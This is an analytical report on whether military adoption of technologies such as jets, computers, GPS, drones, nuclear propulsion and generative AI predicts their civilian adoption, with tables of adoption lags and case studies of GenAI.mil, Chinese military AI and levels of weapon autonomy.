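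Mine clearance is the most natural civilian use. Mines and unexploded shells may contaminate more than 130,000 square kilometres of Ukraine, including farmland. The HALO Trust, a mine-clearance charity, photographs suspected minefields with drones and has tested AI for finding explosives in the images. Safe Pro Group, an American company, offers similar software that it developed with images from Ukraine, and in 2025 was also promoting it to the US Army. These products are useful but are weak examples of spin-off, because the drones are often ordinary commercial models, and governments, charities and aid donors pay for most of the work. Aerial photographs also miss many buried mines, so people and machines still have to search the ground.

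Skydio has a stronger claim to have applied lessons from the war to civilian products. Its earlier drones performed badly in Ukraine, where Russian jamming cut their radio links and GPS. Its staff visited repeatedly, and the company used what they learned in the X10, which it sells to police forces and electricity companies as well as armies. But Skydio began by making consumer drones, so the war improved an existing civilian technology.

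Interceptor drones may also find buyers outside the war. The Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity, reports that the interceptors it funds cost less than $2,000 each and can bring down Russian attack drones. Drone sightings closed Copenhagen's airport in September 2025 and Munich's the following month, giving airports a reason to want such protection. In the United States, an airport's operator can't simply shoot a drone down, because federal law treats it as an aircraft. Police and armed forces are therefore likely to be the first buyers of interceptors for civilian airports.

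## Lags, false alarms and misses across the historical record

People who say that civilians follow the military are usually thinking of computers, jets, the internet, GPS and small drones, so the lags for these technologies are a natural place for a forecaster to start. The first date in the table is when armed forces began to use each technology routinely, or the nearest equivalent. The second is when civilians could first buy it or a service that depended on it. The third, when it spread beyond pioneers and specialists, is partly a matter of judgement.

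| Technology | Routine military use | First civilian sale or service | Wide civilian use | Lag to first sale | Lag to wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet aircraft | 1944, fighters | 1952, Comet | 1958, Boeing 707 | +8 | +14 |
| Computers | 1945, ENIAC | 1951, UNIVAC | About 1962, commercial industry independent of government | +6 | +17 |
| Internet | 1982, MILNET | 1989, commercial e-mail | 1995, private operation | +7 | +13 |
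| GPS | 1991, Gulf War | 1983, survey receivers | About 2008, smartphones | −8 | +17 |
| Small quadcopters | 2022, Ukraine | 2013, Phantom | 2016, general US rule for businesses | −9 | −6 |

The lag to the first sale ranges from −9 to +8 years, with a median of +6. The median is close to the lags for three of the technologies, but civilians were eight or nine years ahead with the other two.

The lag to wide use looks more promising. It ranges from −6 to +17 years with a median of +14, and four of the five lags fall between 13 and 17. A forecaster who had averaged the lags for jets and computers would have expected the internet to spread in 1997 or 1998, only two or three years later than it did. The median of the lags for jets, computers and the internet would have given 2005 for GPS, three years too early. The method would have failed badly for quadcopters, predicting wide civilian use in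 about 2037.

The early successes also depend on dates chosen with hindsight. Counting from the first ARPANET site in 1969 makes the internet's lag 26 years instead of 13. Dating wide use of GPS from the car navigation market of 1993 cuts its lag from 17 years to two. With both changes, the median lag is still 14 years, but the lags range from −6 to +26.

The lag to the first sale is just as sensitive to the choice of dates.

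| Technology | Shortest lag | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|
| Jet aircraft | +1, jet tanker to Boeing 707 | +14, fighters to Boeing 707 |
| Computers | +1, SEAC to UNIVAC | +8, Colossus to UNIVAC |
| Internet | −7, MILNET to Telenet | +20, ARPANET to commercial e-mail |
| GPS | −8, Gulf War to surveyors | +6, first military tests to surveyors |
| Drones | −9, quadcopters in Ukraine to Phantom | +18, Predator to Phantom |

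The median of the shortest lags is −7 years and the median of the longest is +14, so someone could use these five technologies to argue either that the military usually leads or that it usually follows. Some of the longest lags are hard to defend because they count a test as routine use or treat the Phantom as a civilian equivalent of the Predator.

If armies start using a new technology routinely in 2026, and it resembles these five, the lags to wide use in the first table give a two-in-three chance that wide civilian use comes between 2020 and 2043. The new lag is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in a ranking with n past lags, so the chance that it falls between the smallest and the largest is (n − 1) ÷ (n + 1), or two in three for five cases. A conventional 90% interval, which assumes that lags follow a bell curve, runs from 2014 to 2060. Neither interval would help a company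 decide when to invest.

### False alarms

Both intervals also come from these five technologies, all of which reached civilians, so they don't account for the chance that a technology won't. Supersonic flight barely reached civilians. By 1954 the US Air Force had a fighter in service, the F-100, that could fly faster than sound in level flight, and supersonic fighters soon became standard. Airlines had some reason to expect the same, since the military had sponsored about 70% of the major advances in aviation since 1925, according to DoD-NASA-DOT. But when Concorde entered service in 1976, only British Airways and Air France had bought it, and they flew 14 between them. Its Soviet rival, the Tu-144, carried passengers for about seven months. Supersonic airliners burned far more fuel per passenger than ordinary jets, and the United States and other countries banned them from flying at supersonic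 speed over land because of their sonic booms.

Nuclear propulsion is a clearer false alarm, because navies adopted it thoroughly. The first nuclear submarine, USS *Nautilus*, put to sea in 1955. By 1962 the US Navy had 26 nuclear submarines operating and 30 under construction, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear-Powered Ships*. The association, an industry body, counts more than 160 nuclear-powered ships today, most of them submarines.

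Only four nuclear cargo ships have ever sailed. The American *Savannah* could go around the world 14 times on one load of fuel (Rohwer-Kahlmann, 2025, *Can nuclear power curb shipping's huge carbon footprint?*). But it cost $46 million to build, could carry only about 10,000 tons of cargo and needed about $2 million a year in subsidies, and some ports would not let it in. It retired in 1970 after eight years. Germany's *Otto Hahn* made 126 voyages in ten years without technical problems, but its owners converted it to diesel because it was too expensive to run. Japan's *Mutsu* had technical and political problems and also got a diesel engine. Russia's *Sevmorput*, which entered service in 1988, is close to retirement.

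Russian icebreakers are the exception. The *Lenin* entered service in 1959, only four years after *Nautilus*, and larger nuclear icebreakers followed. They have extended the Arctic shipping season from two months a year to ten. An icebreaker needs a lot of power and can't easily refuel in the Arctic, so its requirements are much closer to a submarine's than to an ordinary cargo ship's. The state also subsidized the fleet until 2014.

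Civilian nuclear power in the United States, which grew from the Navy's submarine reactor, is harder to classify because naval use correctly predicted that civilians would have nuclear power but not that its growth would stall. By 1962 seven prototype commercial plants were running, and in the mid-1970s the industry seemed about to expand rapidly, partly because of the oil crisis. Ruttan writes that nobody expected safety, health and environmental concerns to stop its growth by the end of the decade. Nuclear plants still produce nearly a fifth of American electricity.

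### Misses

Electricity, the telephone and the smartphone all reached civilians first. Thomas Edison's company opened a commercial power station in New York in 1882. Alexander Graham Bell invented the telephone in 1876, and Americans already had several million by the time the US government bought 1,300 for military use in 1905. Apple began selling the iPhone in 2007, and the Pentagon did not approve it for use on military networks until 2013. The smartphone contains GPS and other technology that the military helped develop, so a forecaster who followed military research might have anticipated some of its parts.

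These three cases are also famous, so a list drawn up for another purpose is a better guide to how common misses are. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 paper from the UN's intellectual property agency, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo study 31 major technologies from the past two centuries, including railways, tractors, fertiliser, heart surgery and mobile phones. On a rough count, someone who watched only the military would have missed about 27 of them, because armed forces were the first routine users of only four: passenger aviation, air freight, the internet and perhaps solar cells, which first proved useful on satellites.

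That count somewhat understates the military's role. The list includes personal computers but not the large computers that came before them, and it leaves out jets and GPS. It also can't reveal false alarms, because the economists chose technologies that many countries had adopted.

### How electricity reached armed forces

The way armies and navies adopted electricity helps explain why they were not the first to do so. Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that general-purpose technologies change armed forces much as they change an economy. A factory that only replaced its steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came later, when factories gave each machine its own motor and reorganised the work. Armed forces also need related inventions, trained people and new ways of working before they benefit much.

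If this argument is right, the technology should affect many parts of the armed forces, not just weapons. It should also strengthen them indirectly by making the country's factories more productive. Its largest effects should take decades to appear.

The history of electricity broadly fits. Navies and armies used it for searchlights, telegraphs, firing guns and, later, radio and radar. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899 and 55% in 1919, and they helped the factories mass-produce weapons. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the Royal Navy had radio sets by 1900 and a patchy worldwide network by 1914. The US Navy took about 15 years to make full use of radio, partly because senior officers didn't want people on land giving them orders at sea.

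People at the time were bad at predicting how the military would use electricity. Magazines imagined death rays, but the most important uses turned out to be in communications. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

Ding and Dafoe mainly argue that armed forces depend on civilian industry to make good use of a general-purpose technology. Civilians have many more uses for it, so most of the money, skills and further inventions are in the civilian economy. Fiske complained that sailors who became good at electrical work left the Navy for civilian jobs.

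To test the claim, they compare Britain, which had a strong electrical industry, with Russia, which did not. The Russian military tried hard to electrify. It paid for research, trained scientists and was the country's largest buyer of electricity, and its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them. But Russia relied on foreign companies for essential parts, and the First World War cut off its imports. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Russians lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their marching orders, so the Germans could listen to them. The Germans captured about 100,000 Russians. Meanwhile, Britain was reading German naval codes and tracking German ships by their radio signals.

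Russia might have done badly because it was poorer or its armed forces were slow to change. Ding and Dafoe therefore also compare the two countries' submarines, a military technology with few other uses. Russia came much closer to Britain here, with 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, the best of them as good as any foreign ones. This makes general backwardness a less likely explanation, but the comparison has flaws. Submarines used electric motors underwater, and Russia depended on Germany for the diesel engines. A small group of experts can also build 18 good submarines, while an army needs thousands of people who can work a radio. Ding and Dafoe accept that a single case can't establish a general rule.

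If they are right, a strong civilian industry predicts effective military use of a general-purpose technology, rather than the reverse. Russia's experience is also evidence against treating a country's military use as a signal of its civilian use. Its military bought electricity early and enthusiastically, but Russia took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910.

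Their view differs less from Ruttan's than it first appears to. They agree with Ruttan that armed forces helped some general-purpose technologies, including the transistor, in their early years, and argue that civilians take over afterwards. Ruttan also counts aircraft as general-purpose, but they don't, because aircraft have a limited range of uses.

Ding and Dafoe apply the argument to AI, which they consider plausibly as important as electricity. They expect its military effects to come mainly from many improvements in areas such as logistics, intelligence and communications, rather than from autonomous weapons alone. They also think a large supply of ordinary AI engineers will matter more to armed forces than a few star researchers. They write that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects could take until around the 2050s to appear. That timetable may be too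 slow, since they note some evidence that newer general-purpose technologies raise productivity sooner. Fink and colleagues also find that the average wait for adoption fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000.

### Ordinary adoption lags

New technologies usually spread slowly, whoever uses them first. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Later studies of more technologies in fewer countries found similar averages of 42 years (*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, 2022) and 41 years (Fink and colleagues).

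Records rarely give the year in which a country adopted a technology, so the economists Comin and Hobijn inferred it from how use grew. Use tends to grow quickly at first and then more slowly, so of two countries, the one where growth is slowing faster probably adopted the technology more recently. An American inventor patented a steamboat design in 1788. Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft estimates that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. Comin and Hobijn discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or too imprecise.

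The 45-year average isn't directly comparable with the 14-year median for wide use, because it starts from invention and includes many poor countries. The same kind of data can, however, show whether technologies that the military used first spread faster than others of the same age. Fink and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the lag from the year of invention alone:

lag = e^(4.350 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820))

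The next table compares its predictions with their estimates for seven technologies. The last column gives the standard deviation, which measures how much the lag varied between countries.

| Technology | First routine users | Year of invention | Predicted lag | Average lag | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger aviation | Military | 1903 | 31 | 28 | 17 |
| Air freight | Military | 1903 | 31 | 41 | 17 |
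| Internet | Military | 1983 | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| Telephone | Civilian | 1876 | 42 | 51 | 34 |
| Electricity | Civilian | 1882 | 39 | 49 | 21 |
| Mobile phones | Civilian | 1973 | 14 | 14 | 5 |
| Personal computers | Civilian | 1973 | 14 | 14 | 2 |

Passenger aviation spread slightly faster than its age would predict, and air freight spread more slowly. The internet seems to have spread much faster, but Fink and colleagues date its invention to 1983, when ARPANET switched to TCP/IP. If they had started from 1969, its average lag would be about 20 years, longer than the predicted lag of about 15. Small differences mean little, because the curve predicts a typical lag, while a few very late countries can raise the average.

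Military origin doesn't seem to make adoption lags more consistent across countries either. Lags varied less between countries for personal computers than for the internet, even though the internet's average lag was less than half as long. Three military cases are too few to rule out a modest effect. The year of invention is a stronger predictor, accounting for almost half of the variation in the logarithm of the lag. It is also public, so forecasters can use it without knowing anything about the military.

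### Whether cost does the predicting

A defender of military use as a predictor could reply that the false alarms were easy to recognize at the time, because a supersonic airliner would obviously use too much fuel and a cargo ship did not need a submarine's engine. On this view, a sensible forecaster would have ignored those cases and kept the ones where the technology was likely to become affordable.

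The reply overstates how well forecasters can judge costs and politics. Airlines understood their own costs, yet by the late 1960s they had taken out options on more than 70 Concordes. They gave up most of these in the 1970s, as fuel prices rose and governments restricted sonic booms. American electricity companies ordered nuclear reactors on the assumption that a reactor was, as Ruttan puts it, "just another way to boil water". In both cases, the people with the most money at stake misjudged the cost, the politics or both.

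A forecaster who counts military use only after checking that civilians can afford the technology is relying mostly on cost, even if the false alarms had been foreseeable. Military use would improve the forecast only if, among technologies with similar expected costs, those the military used were more likely to spread to civilians or spread sooner. The historical cases are too few and too different from one another to show this.

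Military use probably predicts civilian use best when people doubt that a technology can work. Once engineers have shown that it works, civilian adoption depends more on price, rules and demand. But armed forces often adopt technologies that are expensive, tightly regulated and in little demand among civilians.

The current debate about nuclear cargo ships is mostly about cost and rules. A Norwegian research group has compared 80 new reactor designs and estimates that fuel for one of its favoured designs would cost about 40% less than heavy fuel oil, though nobody has built any of the 80. Marine Link reports on a case study of how cheap marine reactors would have to become to suit the merchant fleet. The International Maritime Organization agreed in June 2025 to update its 1981 rules for civilian nuclear ships and expects the work to take years. According to Rohwer-Kahlmann, insurers and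 port authorities would also have to change their rules.

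## The order of adoption in generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, reached the public about three years before most American military staff could use it at work. Anyone forecasting from research budgets would have expected the military to get it first, because the Pentagon had funded AI research for about sixty years.

### CALO and Siri

Most of DARPA's money for AI research went to universities and non-profit laboratories, and the armed forces used some of the results. Before the 1991 Gulf War, for example, military planners used a DARPA-funded program called DART to schedule the transport of troops and supplies. But small groups of specialists used such programs, and few other military staff used AI at work.

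CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes) is the best-known DARPA project to have led to an AI product for civilians. In 2003 DARPA hired SRI International, a non-profit research institute, to lead a five-year effort to build an office assistant that would learn from its user. About 300 researchers worked on software that could schedule meetings, sort e-mail and prepare documents for commanders and their staff. SRI then set up a company called Siri, which released an iPhone app in February 2010. Apple bought the company two months later and built Siri into the iPhone in October 2011.

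Siri is a spin-off, because DARPA paid for the research with military users in mind. But a forecaster who waited for routine military use would not have predicted Siri in time. Although the Army added some of the project's software to a command system, most soldiers who talked to a digital assistant probably did so first on their own phones. Research funding would have been a better signal because it came about seven years before the app, though DARPA funded many other AI projects that never led to a popular product.

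Today's chatbots derive little from CALO. They use the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Private companies paid for most of the computing needed to train these chatbots, and by then the military was no longer the field's main funder.

### How far behind the military was

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial AI models, on 9 December 2025. *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (Department of War, 2025) names Google's Gemini as the first model on the site. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, joined on 31 August 2026. Claude was also supposed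 to join, but its maker, Anthropic, fell out with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use.

Military adoption could also reasonably be dated to June 2024, when the Air Force opened an experimental chatbot, NIPRGPT, and civilian adoption to August 2023, when OpenAI began selling a version of ChatGPT for large companies.

| Civilian date | Military date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT opens to the public, November 2022 | Air Force's experimental chatbot, June 2024 | −18 months |
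| ChatGPT for large companies, August 2023 | GenAI.mil, December 2025 | −27 months |
| ChatGPT opens to the public, November 2022 | GenAI.mil, December 2025 | −36 months |
| ChatGPT opens to the public, November 2022 | ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, August 2026 | −45 months |

The lag is negative on every line, meaning that the military adopted generative AI after civilians did. For computers, the internet and GPS, the choice of dates could change the lag by many years and sometimes reverse the order, but for generative AI it changes only how late the military was. The result applies to generative AI rather than to all AI, since the Pentagon's Project Maven was already using AI to analyse drone video in 2017.

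Many military staff had been using chatbots at home. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June 2026 that they already knew what the technology could do, but that it "just wasn't available at work". He described the task as catching up with "what's basic in the commercial world" (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). His examples included writing job descriptions and drafting reports to Congress, tasks that closely resemble civilian office work.

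Security explains part of the delay. Military staff handle a lot of unclassified but sensitive information that they can't put into a public chatbot. A former defence official described preparing a model for GenAI.mil as "arduous" in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The department has to find computing power, set up a separate environment and keep track of each user's permissions. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds that environment, and the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

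The Pentagon wasn't clearly the first part of the US government to adopt generative AI, so its use may not predict adoption by other organisations with sensitive data, such as hospitals and banks. According to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform*, federal agencies had access to a government version of ChatGPT from at least January 2025, eleven months before GenAI.mil opened.

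### The 30-day rule

In January 2026 the Pentagon made it official policy to follow the civilian market closely. In an AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote under the heading "AI Model Parity" that the department could not rely on models that were "months or years old". He told its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers for staff to get the latest models "within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for future model purchases.

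Cameron Stanley, who runs that office, has called the department's procurement strategy "commercial-first" (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The official announcement of the military's ChatGPT likewise promised "a familiar commercial experience".

The 30 days start when the public gets the model, so even if the Pentagon always met the deadline, it would usually be a few weeks behind. Its adoption dates would then be almost useless for forecasting civilian adoption, because anyone could work them out by adding a few weeks to the release date, and civilians would already be using the model by then. In Granger's terms, civilian releases would help predict military use, but not the reverse.

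The actual delays have been longer than 30 days.

| Model | Public release | Available to the military | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 15 January 2026, in secret and top-secret clouds | 35 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 27 April 2026, on GenAI.mil | 67 days |
| GPT-5.4 | June 2026 at the latest | 31 August 2026, on GenAI.mil | At least 2 months |

The Gemini delay depends on what counts as a release. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* gives 19 February as the start of a public preview, and Salcedo's *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (2026) reported the Pentagon's announcement on 27 April. Karen Dahut, who heads Google's public-sector business, said that military users were "only eight weeks behind". Some had a shorter wait, because they had been trying a preview for several weeks, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's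 latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). Dahut says Google can get new models approved faster than its competitors because it secures its ordinary commercial cloud with software instead of building separate data centres for government.

ChatGPT took much longer to arrive. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan on 9 February, and in June an OpenAI official expected the launch in early July. It came on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. According to DefenseScoop, the military version started with GPT-5.4, although OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6. Much of the wait was for the first round of security work, so later OpenAI models may arrive faster.

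GPT-5.2 came closest to meeting the deadline, but there is weaker evidence that anyone in the military used it. Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure* (2026) shows only that government customers with classified work could use the model from that date.

### Counting the users

Pentagon officials' figures for how many people use generative AI often measure different things. James Mazol, a senior research official, said there were roughly 80,000 users when the second Trump administration began in January 2025. Michael also gave a figure of 80,000, but for that December, just before GenAI.mil opened. If both are right, use barely grew in 2025, which seems unlikely given how quickly it was growing elsewhere. The two officials may have been citing the same estimate, with one of them giving the wrong date.

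Dahut said the website had 500,000 users within a week of opening and a million within a month. In February, the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* also reported more than a million "unique users". Officials gave figures of 1.2 million and 1.3 million in the same week of April. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reports Mazol's statement that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the website by September.

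These totals include everyone who has used GenAI.mil even once. Mazol estimated that about half a million people used generative AI "pretty much every day". That is 17% of the workforce, or 29% of those who had tried the platform.

In June, Michael claimed that 1.5 million people were using AI every day. The number of prompts makes this hard to believe. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported on 22 May that 1.3 million users had sent more than 57 million prompts in five and a half months, or about 44 each. That is about 350,000 prompts a day, and since each daily user must send at least one, the average number of daily users could not have been much higher. Even if the figures were a month old when published, the limit would be about 430,000 users a day. Use was still growing, but daily prompts would have had to more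 than quadruple within weeks for Michael to be right. He was probably counting everyone who had ever used the platform.

A weekly figure from September is harder to reconcile with the others. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, attributes that number to a top defence official, two days after Mazol said that only 1.7 million people had ever used GenAI.mil. Mazol's figure may have been out of date, since officials were already giving it in early July. The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok could also have brought in many new users. Or the weekly figure may count some people more than once, for example if they used two of the models.

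Officials also disagree about how freely staff chose to use GenAI.mil. Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, called its growth "organic". But the Navy made GenAI.mil its mandatory platform and told its staff to move to it by 30 April (Oliverio, 2026, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*). Hegseth also sent all personnel a memorandum when the platform opened. Some of the growth therefore came from people switching from older tools, and it doesn't show how fast staff would have adopted AI on their own.

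### Comparing the military with civilian workplaces

The Pentagon's figures look high compared with the best-known statistics for American business. The Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In autumn 2026, about 25% of firms said they had, as did about 41% of firms with 250 or more employees. In autumn 2025, shortly before GenAI.mil opened, Gallup asked more than 22,000 workers how often they used AI in their jobs.

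| Group | Date | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms | Autumn 2026 | Firm used AI in the past two weeks | About 25% |
| US firms with 250 or more staff | Autumn 2026 | Firm used AI in the past two weeks | About 41% |
| US workers | Autumn 2025 | Used AI at work at least a few times a week | 26% |
| US workers | Autumn 2025 | Used AI at work every day | 12% |
| Pentagon personnel | September 2026 | Had ever used GenAI.mil | 57% |
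| Pentagon personnel | September 2026 | Used generative AI almost every day | 17% |

The 57% and the 25% do not show that the military is ahead, because the Census figure is a share of firms. A firm counts as a user whether one employee uses AI or all of them do, so the Pentagon would count as a user if it were surveyed as a single firm.

The share of firms that use AI can differ a lot from the share of workers who do. For example, a town might have one company with 1,000 employees, 600 of whom use AI, and nine shops with 10 employees each, where only one person across all nine shops uses AI. Two of the ten firms (20%) would use AI, but 601 of the 1,090 workers (55%) would. Most real firms are small, so the Census figure is a poor measure of how many people use AI at work.

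The Gallup survey is a better comparison because it counts workers. Its 12% for daily use is close to the Pentagon's 17%, but the Pentagon's figure is ten months newer, and civilian use probably rose in that time. Gallup also relied on workers' own answers, while Mazol gave an estimate without saying how the department made it. Many soldiers and sailors spend little time at a desk, which would tend to lower military use, but the Pentagon also employs hundreds of thousands of civilians in office jobs.

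At most, these figures show that the Pentagon started about three years late and reached roughly the civilian level of daily use within a year. This is fast for such a large organisation, and companies that have been slow to adopt AI might learn from how it did so. The Mack Institute's lessons for private firms could help those companies even if they don't predict what firms in general will do.

### Whether the military could lead again

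Early access to new models could put the government ahead of the public. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which AI companies would give the US government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. If military staff started using a model as soon as the government received it, the Pentagon, which has been at least a month behind the public, would be up to a month ahead.

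Access isn't the same as routine use, however. Officials who test a model for dangerous abilities have not adopted it, and the security work for GenAI.mil has so far taken longer than 30 days. A one-month lead would also be too short for most forecasts. Companies usually announce or sell a new model soon after they finish it, so outsiders would learn little from military use that the company would not reveal a few weeks later.

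The government could also gain a lead by delaying civilian access. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In the same month as the executive order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. If such delays became long and common, military use might begin to precede civilian use even if the military adopted models no faster than before. The length of the lag would then depend on government decisions, as it did with GPS.

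The military could also be ahead in classified work without the public knowing. Mazol says the Pentagon will put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks and into its most restricted programmes. Michael has described using AI to choose the best time to strike a target, given the weather and the positions of friendly forces, though he said people still chose the targets without AI. He also wants to use AI to simulate weapons before anyone builds them. Airlines and carmakers have similar scheduling and design problems, so civilians might benefit from some of this work. But a forecaster could not use a secret lead, as with the Corona spy satellites, and the models that officials have discussed publicly are still mostly commercial.

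In 2026, Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, pointed to rising defence investment as a reason the military might regain its lead. The Pentagon has asked for close to $30 billion in fiscal 2027 for AI supercomputers and other computing infrastructure, according to DefenseScoop. It needs some of its own because it does secret work on computers disconnected from outside networks. The request is smaller than the "hundreds of billions" of dollars of private investment in American AI mentioned in Hegseth's own memorandum. In the 1950s, by contrast, the government paid for most of the computer field. The Pentagon also plans to use most of the new computers to run AI, and buying computers does not by itself produce a better model than the public can use.

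Military funding could matter more for the kinds of AI that companies neglect. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT is a poor fit for combat because it needs a good connection and a lot of computing power. Armies therefore have a strong reason to pay for small models that work on a drone or a soldier's radio when an enemy jams the signal. Farmers, miners and ships' crews often have poor connections too, and might buy such models later. This would be a spin-off much like the older ones, but military use would then predict only a small part of civilian AI use.

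### China

The available evidence suggests that the order of adoption was the same in China, even though the government there encourages companies and the armed forces to share technology, a policy called military-civil fusion. Baidu, a Chinese internet company, opened its chatbot to the public on 31 August 2023, after winning government approval. By June 2025 China had more than 500 million users of generative AI, according to the official China Internet Network Information Center.

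The earliest public signs of military interest came from research. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Reuters, 2024) describes a June 2024 paper by researchers, some of them from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science. They had adapted a model to answer questions about military intelligence. The American company Meta had released the original model in February 2023. The paper doesn't show that any unit used the adapted model.

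Chinese military hospitals offer better evidence of use. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model in January 2025, and the *South China Morning Post* reported that a hospital belonging to the army's Central Theatre Command had approved it for use by March. The delay of about two months was similar to Gemini's on GenAI.mil, but the hospital's approval came more than nine months before Hegseth announced his 30-day rule. Anyone can download R1 and run it on their own computers, so the hospital did not have to wait for DeepSeek to build a special version. A hospital is also a much easier place to start than a command post, since civilian hospitals were adopting the same model at the same time.

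The Chinese army may have secretly used other models before then. It publishes no count of users like the Pentagon's, and its contract notices show what it wants to buy rather than what its soldiers use. The notices also show that it buys from civilian suppliers. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. It found that state-owned defence companies still led the market, but private firms and universities without a traditional military role were also winning contracts.

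## Military autonomy and civilian autonomy

An organisation can adopt AI early and still give it little freedom to act, so adoption dates are a poor guide to autonomy. The US Navy has let some guns fire at incoming missiles by themselves since about 1980, while many of the Pentagon's AI users today ask a chatbot for a draft and then edit it. A four-level scale of autonomy lets readers compare military and civilian systems.

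| Level | What the person does | Military example | Civilian example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Makes the decision | Project Maven marks possible targets on a screen | A navigation app suggests a route |
| Acts after approval | Approves each action | An attack drone steers itself into a target its pilot has chosen | A coding agent asks before it runs a command |
| Acts unless stopped | Watches and can step in | A ship's gun in automatic mode | A car steers itself while its driver watches the road |
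| Acts alone within limits | Sets the limits beforehand | Israel's Harpy drone circles an area and attacks any enemy radar it detects | A driverless taxi carries passengers around one city |

The level of autonomy applies to a task, not to a whole machine. A driverless taxi steers without help, but people decide which cities it serves. A high level of autonomy also does not imply intelligence, since a landmine acts alone but can detect little more than pressure.

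### Automatic ship defence

In 1980 the Navy began equipping its ships with the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun. In automatic mode it detects a fast object heading for the ship, calculates whether it is a threat, fires and keeps correcting its aim. The crew can switch it off but doesn't approve each burst, because a missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres in less than seven seconds.

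The job also suits a machine because few things other than missiles fly low and fast towards a warship. The gun can still fire at the wrong target. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on USS *Jarrett* fired at chaff, a cloud of metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released to confuse missiles, and some rounds hit the *Missouri*.

Civilians accepted a similar machine at about the same time. Mercedes-Benz began selling cars with airbags in late 1980. An airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second of a crash, and it does so without waiting for a person's approval. Neither device led to the other. In both cases a person would have been too slow, and engineers could specify in advance when the machine should act.

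### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones and satellites were recording far more than analysts could watch. Maven's software mostly advises people. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how the software draws a yellow box around each possible target in live video. A person checks the label and selects a target, the software ranks the available weapons by factors such as distance and fuel, and the person orders the strike.

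The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's image analysis in January 2023, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. The best-known figures for Maven are about speed. An NGA official cited in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude had raised it to 5,000. The figures are hard to check, since CSIS traces the last increase to an anonymous official in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

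Processing a target is also different from striking it. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

Exercises suggest that the gain in productivity is real. In 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the NGA's director said that one team had cut its time from detecting a target to attacking it from hours to minutes. But exercises rarely include an enemy trying hard to fool the software.

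None of this moved Maven up the scale, because a person still orders each strike, but it does leave less time to think about each decision. If 20 people working 12-hour shifts check 100 targets a day, they can spend 144 minutes of one person's time on each target, compared with less than three minutes if they check 5,000.

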